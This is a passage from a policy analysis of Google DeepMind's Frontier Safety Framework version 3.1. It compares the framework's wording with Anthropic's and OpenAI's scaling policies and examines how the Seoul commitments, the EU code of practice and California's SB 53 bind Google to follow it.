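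Google could answer nearly all of these points and keep its freedom to judge. Staff would still decide whether Larch was safe to release, but people outside would know who had decided and whom they had consulted. The review's requests for a more precise stealth TCL and a clearer line between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm would narrow Google's freedom a little. Where that line falls could determine whether Google had to write a safety case for Larch.

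The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compares companies on a series of indicators in its AI Safety Index. One indicator, described in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), covers how much each company published about its tests. For biological and chemical risks, the July 2025 edition credited Google with a "moderate level of detail" on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including numerical results and a CBRN classification under its framework. Anthropic got "high" for Claude Opus 4, with more than ten evaluations, and DeepSeek had published nothing on these risks for its R1 model.

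That comparison is more than a year old, and the Argon report may have changed Google's position. It also rewards disclosure, and a company could describe its tests at length and still release a model it should have kept back. The two reviews share this limit, because a reviewer working from published documents can see whether Google explained a decision but usually can't tell whether the decision was right.

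Outside testers can check more of Google's judgement because they work with the model itself. The Argon report has sections on independent testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. If testers found that the model gave more help than Google had estimated, they could challenge Google's view of how near the model was to a threshold. They could not check a waiver in the same way. To find out whether level 2 protection was adequate for Larch, they would have to inspect Google's security and know which other models staff had compared Larch with, and version 3.1 does not give anyone outside the company that access.

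## How a research framing differs from a promise

A company makes a commitment when it tells others what it will do if a certain condition arises. A commitment from Google would give outsiders a standard for judging its decisions, and grounds for complaint if it didn't follow through.

Suppose a builder tells a client, "I expect to finish by June." This is a forecast, and the client is gambling if they arrange to move in July because of it. The builder makes a commitment by saying, "If I haven't finished by June, I'll pay your rent until I do." The builder may still refuse to pay, but the client then has a complaint that anyone can understand without knowing about building.

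A commitment does not have to last forever or be enforceable in court. A builder who promises to cover a client's rent could do so only until Christmas, or keep the right to change the terms with a month's notice. But if the builder can withdraw the promise on the day the rent is due, the client has nothing to rely on. A company whose science is still developing can also make commitments that expire or that it can change with notice.

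Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses several kinds of wording that commit Google to different degrees. It "recommends" a security level for each CCL, as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". Because this recommendation is addressed to the whole field, Google would be about as accountable for ignoring it as a rival would. Google also "aims" to tell governments about certain dangerous models, so it could fail to tell them and still say that it had intended to.

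Some of the wording is firmer. External release of a model that has reached a misuse threshold will "take place only after" the governance function accepts the remaining risk. This is a commitment, even though Google does not call it one, because it sets a condition for release and people could fairly complain if Google skipped the review. It is hard to enforce, however, since Google judges both whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the risk is acceptable, and outsiders would rarely know if Google had broken it.

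### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky described a kind of promise for AI developers that he had worked on with METR in 2023. Under this promise, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and if necessary it will delay releasing or developing the model until they are ready.

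Karnofsky's main example is a model that can give expert advice on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined user from getting such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet these conditions would not release the model or even keep it.

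Testers can't measure the real danger directly, because that would involve making and releasing weapons, but they can give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty. Suppose they did this with Larch, the imaginary model strong in biology, and four of twenty volunteers succeeded with its help, while none of another twenty succeeded without it. The 20 per cent would be only a rough guide to the real danger. But a developer that accepted this figure and had made Karnofsky's commitment would have to protect Larch to both standards or give it up.

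Under version 3.1, the same result would be evidence about whether Larch had reached the CBRN CCL. Even if Larch had reached it, Google could accept weaker security than it recommends.

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments might appeal to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models soon would also expect the safeguards soon, while a sceptic would expect the developer to do little more than run tests.

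METR had already set out what a policy of this kind should cover, under its earlier name of ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer has to settle five things:

| Component | What the developer should settle | What Google has in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which signs of dangerous capability would make it unsafe to go on | CCLs, TCLs and alert thresholds |
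| Protections | Which safeguards it needs to contain catastrophic risk | Recommended security levels, and a process for choosing deployment safeguards |
| Evaluation | How it will promptly catch early warnings | Early warning evaluations before the first external release and after some later gains |
| Response | Whether it is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly | Conditions for accepting a risk, but no stated pause |
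| Accountability | How outsiders can check that it keeps the policy and does not change it in a rushed or opaque way | Internal governance, and a yearly review that Google need not publish |

A research group could write down limits, protections and evaluations without committing to anything, because these record what it thinks is dangerous and how to detect and contain it. A policy becomes a promise mainly by setting out how the company will respond when a limit is reached and how it will be held accountable, and these are the least developed parts of Google's framework.

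Karnofsky and METR also saw if-then commitments as experiments. Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. METR hoped developers would work out practical methods that could later inform regulation. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

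On this view, Google was right to publish an unfinished framework. By trying it out, Google could learn whether its evaluations were practical. But it could learn little about whether a pledge to pause would survive commercial pressure unless it made a firm one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their rules

Anthropic used the language of promises from the start. In an early edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it called its rules "commitments" and said they were in the spirit of work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its "commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures.

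Anthropic kept this language in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the same summary, Anthropic wrote that it was updating the policy with lessons from the past year and that governing these risks should be "iterative". So a company can present a policy as a promise while admitting that it is still learning how to write such policies.

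OpenAI labelled its first Preparedness Framework (2023) "Beta", but stated its limits on models without hedging. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes the rule that only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards "can be deployed", and says OpenAI could further develop only those scoring "high" or below.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviews version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which no longer uses those scores. A model at OpenAI's "High" threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI writes that it does not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model at "Critical" creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for it even during development.

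| | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company describes its rules | "Protocols" that represent its current understanding | "A public commitment" | Safeguards that models "are required to have" |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Only after the governance function accepts the risk | Not without measures that keep the risk acceptable | Not at "High" until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk |
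| Training it further | Acceptable if Google judges the security adequate | Not without those measures | At "Critical", only with safeguards during development |

Google and Anthropic both say they will not release a dangerous model until the risk is low enough, and each decides for itself what is low enough. They differ more on further training, where Anthropic had promised to stop and Google only describes when it would find continuing acceptable.

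METR lists Google's framework among twelve frontier safety policies, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and describes them all as protocols that developers "have committed to". Google accepts the comparison, since it links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in a footnote as part of the wider discussion that informed its own.

In December 2025 METR also counted Google among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and the eight with conditions for halting development. It was reviewing version 3.0, from which Google had removed its clause about putting work on hold, so METR was probably counting Google's conditions for accepting risk instead. That is fair for deployment but generous for development, because stating when work may continue does not quite commit a company to stopping otherwise.

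A strongly worded promise can also be weak. If a company promises to pause until it meets a standard that it can easily meet, the promise hardly restricts it. Anthropic's pledge depended on safety procedures that the company wrote itself, and in 2024 it had not yet defined its higher safety levels. Comparing policies therefore requires looking at what each company would have to do, as well as whether it uses the word "commit".

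### Stein-Perlman's criticism and DeepMind's reply

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that Google never used the word "commit", and it still doesn't in version 3.1. His other complaint, that Google used "aim" too much, is now weaker because Google states some duties outright, including the assessment before a new model's first external release, and uses "will" for others.

His main argument was that Google did not deserve much credit for plans it was free to abandon, although he thought the plans in version 1.0 seemed reasonable and that it was helpful for a company to describe what it expected to do. Ideally, he wrote, a company would make firm commitments, describe its other expectations, and clearly distinguish between them. Google still does not make that distinction clear in version 3.1, so readers have to work out from the verb whether each sentence is a commitment or an expectation.

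Stein-Perlman also argued that the framework was too imprecise for Google to commit to. Google could have promised to run tests at certain intervals, but it could not have promised particular safeguards because it had not said which test results would require which safeguards.

Karnofsky noticed the same gap and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the connection. He was more generous overall, because he took into account that Google intended to connect them in a later version, and he quoted Google's clause about putting work on hold as an example of an if-then commitment. That clause is the best evidence against the claim that version 1.0 contained no commitments at all, but it was a weaker commitment than Anthropic's pledge because it left Google an alternative to stopping.

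The DeepMind staff member who replied to Stein-Perlman, probably Rohin Shah, said DeepMind wanted to try out the framework before committing to it. This was a reasonable position in May 2024. A company that commits too early to a bad test may have to choose between breaking its word and holding back a harmless model, and either choice would make people take the next commitment less seriously. METR itself worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms.

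The reply amounts to "not yet", so it becomes weaker as time passes. Google had expected to have the framework fully in operation by early 2025, and has since used it on several generations of models. It has also removed part of the obstacle that Stein-Perlman described. In version 2.0 it matched each misuse CCL to a security level, which made that part of the framework precise enough to promise. Google still called the levels recommendations, though it may have had good reasons other than imprecision.

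The staff member did not say what would end the trial. If Google had named a condition, such as a year of use without major problems, people could have asked in 2025 whether Google had met it and what the company would now commit to.

### Conditions about other developers

Google's strongest reason for caution is that some safeguards do little good if only one company adopts them. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google therefore called certain safeguards "recommendations for the industry collectively" and wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

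A promise can depend on what someone else does. Suppose two neighbours need a flood wall that crosses both their gardens. If Ann says, "I'll build my half if you build yours," Ben can hold her to it by building his. If she says, "Whether I build my half may depend on whether you build yours," Ben could finish his half and have no grounds for complaint if she did nothing. Google's condition was like Ann's vaguer statement. Google did not say how many companies had to adopt similar protocols, how similar those protocols had to be, or that it would keep to its own once the other companies had adopted theirs.

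Google DeepMind dropped this condition in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). In that version and in version 3.1, it says instead that the safeguards work best when the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is a claim about what the safeguards can achieve, and it no longer suggests that Google might not adopt the protocols.

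Rivals still affect Google's decisions about individual models, because Google can take their weaker safeguards into account when it judges residual risk and security. Its wording on security now also gives careless rivals more influence. In version 2.0, Google said it might adjust a recommended security level if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.1, the comparison is with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied", so similar models no longer need a clean record, and another company's poor security is enough.

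Like Google, METR wanted an exception for competition. It recommended one in 2023 because cautious developers might otherwise slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. But METR's exception was narrow. A developer could continue only if it believed that the risks from other companies' progress were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including pressing hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

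Karnofsky suggested simpler wording, under which a company might stop following its commitments if a developer not following them came close to building more capable models. Even this wording depends on a specific event, whereas Google's 2025 condition could have applied while Google was well ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted exceptions closer to METR's. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and make the case to the US government for regulation. When OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks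 had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

The METR, Anthropic and OpenAI exceptions require a company to tell people when it lowers its standards because of a competitor. Google has no such duty, so it could release Larch partly because a rival's model had weaker safeguards and never mention the rival. Google may have dropped its general condition about other developers, but people outside the company may never learn that competition affected a particular decision.

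### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted nearly two and a half years, until the company replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic attributed the change partly to what it had learned. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of the announcement, the new version reflected more than two years of using the policy and dealt better with practical problems. Google gives similar reasons for its revisions. A company can therefore use a research framing to explain why it is withdrawing a promise.

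Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, begins with a section of recommendations for the whole industry. Google had also made recommendations to the industry in 2025. However, Anthropic kept an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and its policy provides for published risk reports and outside review.

Someone could argue that this episode vindicates Google's wording. A voluntary promise lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Anthropic had made perhaps the clearest promise of any developer, but gave it up when keeping it threatened to leave the company behind. On this view, Anthropic's promise was no firmer than Google's stated intentions, and Google was more honest because it said from the start that its approach might change.

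A promise that people wrongly trust can also do harm. A government might put off regulating AI because companies have promised to pause, only for the companies to drop the promise. In October 2023, METR edited its explanation of responsible scaling policies after readers worried that it seemed to present them as a good substitute for regulation.

The best reply is that a promise can change what a company does even if the company later drops it. Anthropic said that its security, trust and safety, and other teams had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. This is the company's own account, and it might have hired many of these people anyway. But a public, self-imposed deadline gives managers a reason to spend money on safeguards before they need them.

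Google says openly in the framework that it may change, but is less candid about this in other statements. On its safety page, Google DeepMind calls the framework a set of protocols that "ensure" its most advanced models remain reliable, thoroughly tested and aligned with human values. In 2024, Google told the public that measures like the framework would ensure that it met its commitments under the AI Principles. Someone who read only those statements could reasonably have taken them as promises.

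Google also withdrew its statement about putting work on hold, five months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to do the same. This suggests that Google's cautious wording was no more accurate a guide to its future behaviour than Anthropic's pledge.

The opposing argument, in favour of promises, is that outsiders cannot make a company pause, but they can criticise it, refuse to work for it or ask politicians to step in. To do this effectively, they need to show that the company has gone back on its word, which they can do only if it made a promise.

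The press coverage gives this argument some support. Anthropic's change made headlines as a retreat, and the newsletter Transformer called its article "The end of voluntary pauses". When Google removed its hold clause in September 2025, its announcement did not mention the removal, and iTnews reported the new version of the framework as a strengthening of the rules. Google published the next version without a press release, according to frontierrisk. But Anthropic's pledge was better known and more strongly worded than Google's clause, so its removal was bound to get more attention.

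Google's defenders could reply that outsiders can notice a retreat even without a promise, since anyone can compare the published versions and see that the clause is gone.

People can notice that a clause has been dropped under either framing, but a promise gives them stronger grounds to object. If someone complains that the hold clause has disappeared, Google can answer that it always said its approach would change. Anthropic can also say that circumstances have changed, but it has to explain why it is no longer doing what it publicly committed to do, and other people can judge whether the explanation is good enough. It may be a good one, for example that a pause by one company would achieve nothing while several others carried on.

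Outsiders' ability to object has not so far brought back Anthropic's old policy. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still had the structure introduced in February. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and METR expected them to be insufficient by themselves. Anthropic's retreat supports both predictions. A promise gives outsiders a stronger complaint, which may be worth having, but the complaint may not be enough to change the company's mind.

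If critics attack Anthropic for breaking a promise and say less about companies that never made one, developers may learn to write "aim" and "may" rather than make commitments. Critics can avoid this by judging separately whether a company acts safely and whether it does what it said it would. A company that promises nothing cannot fail the second test and shouldn't get credit for passing it.

Google could make some promises while still maintaining that the science is young. It could promise to announce any loosening of the framework, with the reason, a month before the change takes effect, and to disclose whenever it relies on a rival's weaker safeguards to justify a release. Neither promise would require Google to know how dangerous a model is or stop it from revising its thresholds. But if Google released a model under a rule it had quietly relaxed the week before, people could point to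 a specific breach.

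## What happens when outside rules require Google to follow its framework

Since January 2026, a California law has required Google to publish its reasons when it makes an important change to its framework, a requirement close to the first of those promises. Google has also signed up to two other sets of rules, one agreed in Seoul in 2024 and one drawn up for the European Union in 2025. All three rely on companies to write and follow their own safety frameworks.

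None of these rules stops Google from revising its framework, but Google still has to follow the current version. It is harder to say what that requires, because the framework leaves most decisions to Google.

### The Seoul commitments

Google published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, around a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, Google and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which METR describes in its review of safety policies. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google, which already had one, released version 2.0 six days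 before that summit opened.

In the firmest part of the Seoul text, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Google has never put a promise that strong in the framework itself, and the Seoul commitment did not change when Google removed its own weaker hold clause. So Google has promised more about severe risks than its AI Principles and framework suggest, but in a document that neither emphasises.

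The promise has large gaps. Each company sets its own thresholds, so Google could keep the commitment by raising a threshold that a model was about to cross. The companies also promised to stop only if they *cannot* apply adequate safeguards, so they could continue while still working on those safeguards. No regulator enforces the text, and signing it was voluntary.

Outsiders have struggled to find out whether companies are keeping the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated companies on whether they had signed and implemented them. Some of its ratings relied on companies' survey answers, and the institute could not tell how much of the published framework some signatories were using.

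### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that Google broke the Seoul commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, calling the release experimental. It published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller one later that month.

On 29 August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the signatories included digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and former defence secretary Lord Browne. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test its models. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments,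 including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Both sides could find support in the Seoul text. The companies had promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, and for about three weeks people were using a leading model with no published safety results. But the text sets no deadline for publication and does not define deployment, so Google could argue that a later report was enough. The letter was largely about when Google told the public, but Google's reply mostly addressed whether it had tested the model.

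### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

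The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way. On 30 July Google said it would sign, though it worried that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign.

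The code's chapter on safety and security requires each signatory to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date. It goes into much more detail than the Seoul commitments:

- The company must define tiers of risk that are measurable, and justify them.
- It must estimate when it expects its models to pass the highest tier that they have already reached.
- It may proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable.
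- It must assess the framework at least every 12 months, covering both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.
- When it updates the framework, it must record how and why.

Google's published framework meets some of these requirements more clearly than others. A tier defined by a phrase like "severe scale" is hard to measure, and version 3.1 still lacks the forecasts that Google planned in 2024. Google may nonetheless be complying with the code, because the Commission's AI Office may have a longer version than the public does. Signatories send the office their full framework and need to publish only a summary, and only if that helps address systemic risk.

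The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion.

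The Commission would impose such a fine for breaching the Act, since the code is voluntary. But a signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its easiest way to show that it complied with the Act. This gives Google a strong reason to follow its framework in Europe. The code allows Google to rewrite the framework, as long as the new version meets the code's requirements and the AI Office sees the reasons for the change.

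### California's SB 53

California's law binds companies to their frameworks more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a week after Google published version 3.0, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

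The Act's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Google easily meets the revenue threshold, and its newest models very probably meet the computing threshold.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use and security. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Act requires companies to carry out the practices they describe, not only disclose them. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, named Google DeepMind among the companies that had already adopted similar practices and wrote that developers would now be "legally held to this standard".

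Google has to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Google's February 2026 progress report claims that outside testing "validates" its models' adherence to the framework. A claim like that could now get Google into legal trouble if it were misleading.

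The Act would also have settled most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders were involved in them. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could have argued that an experimental release was for evaluation, but this would have been hard to defend because it offered the model to the public as a product.

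A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Alphabet took in that much revenue about every minute and a half in 2024. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). Only California's attorney general can bring a case, so someone harmed by a breach could not sue under this part of the Act.

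The attorney general also has to find out about the breach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

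The Act protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report one internally. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The Act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the public cannot see them.

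The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Google's CBRN threshold fits this definition well, but other parts of the framework do not. The definition doesn't list harmful manipulation, and the cyber CCL is mostly about models that help human attackers. If Google skipped a safety case for a model that reached the manipulation CCL, it could argue that this part of its document is not a "frontier AI framework" in the legal sense. The European code does cover manipulation, along with CBRN, cyber attacks and loss of control.

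### Which document Google uses to comply

Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presents as its response to SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy continues alongside it. According to frontierrisk, OpenAI also has a separate compliance document. Google does not appear to have one, which frontierrisk's author tentatively welcomes.

Google therefore seems to rely on the Frontier Safety Framework itself, although Google DeepMind names no law in version 3.1 that the document is meant to satisfy. The closest it comes is a footnote link to Anthropic's page about its SB 53 framework, cited as part of the wider discussion that informed Google's own. Google would find it hard to argue that the framework is not its SB 53 document, because unless it has published another one that reviewers have missed, it would be admitting that it had failed to publish any.

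Google avoided the language of commitment, but it appears to have only one framework, so California can penalise the company for breaking many of the framework's rules. Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment, but it put its legal duties in a different document.

The wording of the two latest versions also suggests that Google had the law in mind:

| Wording in Google's framework | Version | Similar wording elsewhere |
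|---|---|---|
| An early review if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined" | 3.0 and 3.1 | Almost the same trigger in the European code |
| "Systemic risk" | 3.0 only | The AI Act's term for the risks of the most capable models |
| "Post-market monitoring" and "model-independent information" | 3.0 and 3.1 | Both terms are in the European code |
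| Reviewed, not updated, at least once a year | New in 3.1 | SB 53 requires a yearly review, with updates "as appropriate" |
| Deciding whether a new version is a "substantial modification" | New in 3.1 | SB 53 requires a company to describe how it decides when a model is "substantially modified" |
| Protecting weights from "unauthorized modification" | New in 3.1 | The same phrase in SB 53 |
| Internal governance to "ensure the robust implementation of the processes" | New in 3.1 | SB 53 requires governance practices "to ensure implementation of these processes" |

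In both versions, Google also says that it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which allows for laws that require it. The definition of a frontier model in version 3.1's glossary seems to combine wording from two laws. "Significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities" are phrases from the AI Act, and "a wide range of distinctive tasks" is in SB 53's definition of a foundation model.

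Google has not said that either law caused these changes, so the link is an inference. Lawmakers borrowed heavily from what companies were already doing, so influence could also have run the other way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. But both texts were final before version 3.1 came out, so neither can have copied the wording that was new in that version, and the matches are too close and too many to be a coincidence.

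If the inference is right, it explains some revisions that the science did not. The unexplained change from "updated" to "reviewed" and the one-paragraph governance section would both make sense if a lawyer had checked the document against SB 53's list. Outside rules may also partly explain why Google added manipulation as a risk domain in version 3.0, ten weeks after the European code named it as one of four risks every signatory must consider. Google said the new threshold built on its research, and both explanations could be true.

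Legal pressure has not made AI developers' safety frameworks precise. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Google DeepMind and four other developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

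SB 53 may even encourage companies to make vague commitments. A company that promises to test its models every three months breaks the law if it misses a test, but one that promises to test them "as appropriate" probably doesn't. Version 3.1 of Google's framework came out after the Act took effect and tightened several rules, so the framework hasn't simply become vaguer. Still, Google's lawyers now have a reason to object whenever its researchers want to put a number in it. The European code counters this incentive by requiring measurable tiers, as long as the Commission insists on them.

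### A quiet change to one threshold

Larch, the imaginary model strong in biology, illustrates the difference the law makes. Google's CBRN threshold covers help for people with low to medium resources. Suppose Larch mostly helps people with medium resources, and on 1 March Google narrows the threshold to people with low resources. Larch no longer reaches the CCL, so it needs no safety case, and Google releases it on 8 March.

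Under the 2024 text alone, Google could have done this without breaking any rule. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the first version, which had no procedure for amendments, so Google could have published the new threshold before the launch, a year later or never. If it had published the change, readers could have compared the two versions and complained, but Google would not have owed anyone an explanation.

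If Google kept the change secret, its staff would be using one threshold while its website showed another. Google would be violating SB 53 by not following its published framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Larch's transparency report would also have to summarise the risk assessment and the other steps Google took to follow the framework. If the report implied that Google had applied the published threshold, that could be a misleading statement and a second violation.

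Under SB 53, Google would have until 31 March to publish the new version with a justification. If it did, this would probably be legal, even though Larch would have been on sale for three weeks before the public saw the reason. The Act does not require a change to be public before it takes effect, and no official has the power to reject a weak justification. Google might get away with writing that its understanding of the risk had improved. But the explanation would be public and dated, so biologists could dispute it, and the attorney general could act on it if it was knowingly false.

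Under SB 53, Google could change how it interprets its framework without changing the text. It decides whether a model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale" by using reference scenarios that it has not published. It could make those scenarios less alarming, reach the same result for Larch, and say that it had not modified the framework. The attorney general might disagree, but would first have to learn of the change, most likely from an employee. SB 53 is weakest in this case because so much of the threshold's meaning is outside the published text.

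The Commission is better placed to catch this last kind of change because it can ask Google for the scenarios and the reasoning behind its decision on Larch without needing a whistleblower. But the Commission would first have to decide that Larch was worth investigating.

Version 3.1, Google's first revision after SB 53 took effect, has already raised the question of what counts as a justification. Its list of changes gives a purpose for some of them, such as protecting models against insiders, but omits the removal of the second instrumental-reasoning threshold. Google could call that removal immaterial because version 3.0 had described the threshold as illustrative. The Act does not define "material", so the outcome would depend on whether the attorney general challenged the omission and what a court decided.

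### A standards body and the White House accord

SB 53 and the European code both make companies follow frameworks before anyone has good tests for the dangers those frameworks cover. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called instead for a standards body that would test frontier models. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, and testing would become mandatory once the tests had proved sound.

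This policy rests on the argument that the science is young, which is more convincing here than as a reason for Google to keep its own rules loose. A legal requirement to pass a bad test could keep a harmless model off the market or, worse, lead to a dangerous one being certified. Companies that took part early would help find the bad tests while mistakes still did little harm. An outside body would also have less reason than a developer to decide that a model had passed.

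Making a voluntary framework mandatory is difficult because testers can always name some way to improve a test, and a company that dislikes a result has a motive to do so. DeepMind's open-ended trial of its own framework shows this risk. Someone other than the developers would therefore need to decide when a test is good enough, preferably by a standard set in advance.

SB 53 mostly avoids the problem, because a company can publish its framework, report incidents and explain its revisions before anyone has good tests. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things".

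The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the executives' support for self-regulation in Washington with the AI bills Newsom was then considering.

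Google's framework does not name its governance function and lacks outside checks. In principle, a board committee and an outside auditor would help fill these gaps if Google gave them enough access and authority.

Google could make these measures enforceable by writing them into the Frontier Safety Framework. A promise in the accord to use an outside auditor has no legal force, but if Google repeated it in the framework, California could penalise the company for breaking it, at least where it concerned catastrophic risk. Whether Google does this in the next version will be a fair test of how seriously it takes the accord. But Google also has a reason to leave the measures out, because under SB 53 California can penalise a company only for breaking what it has written down.

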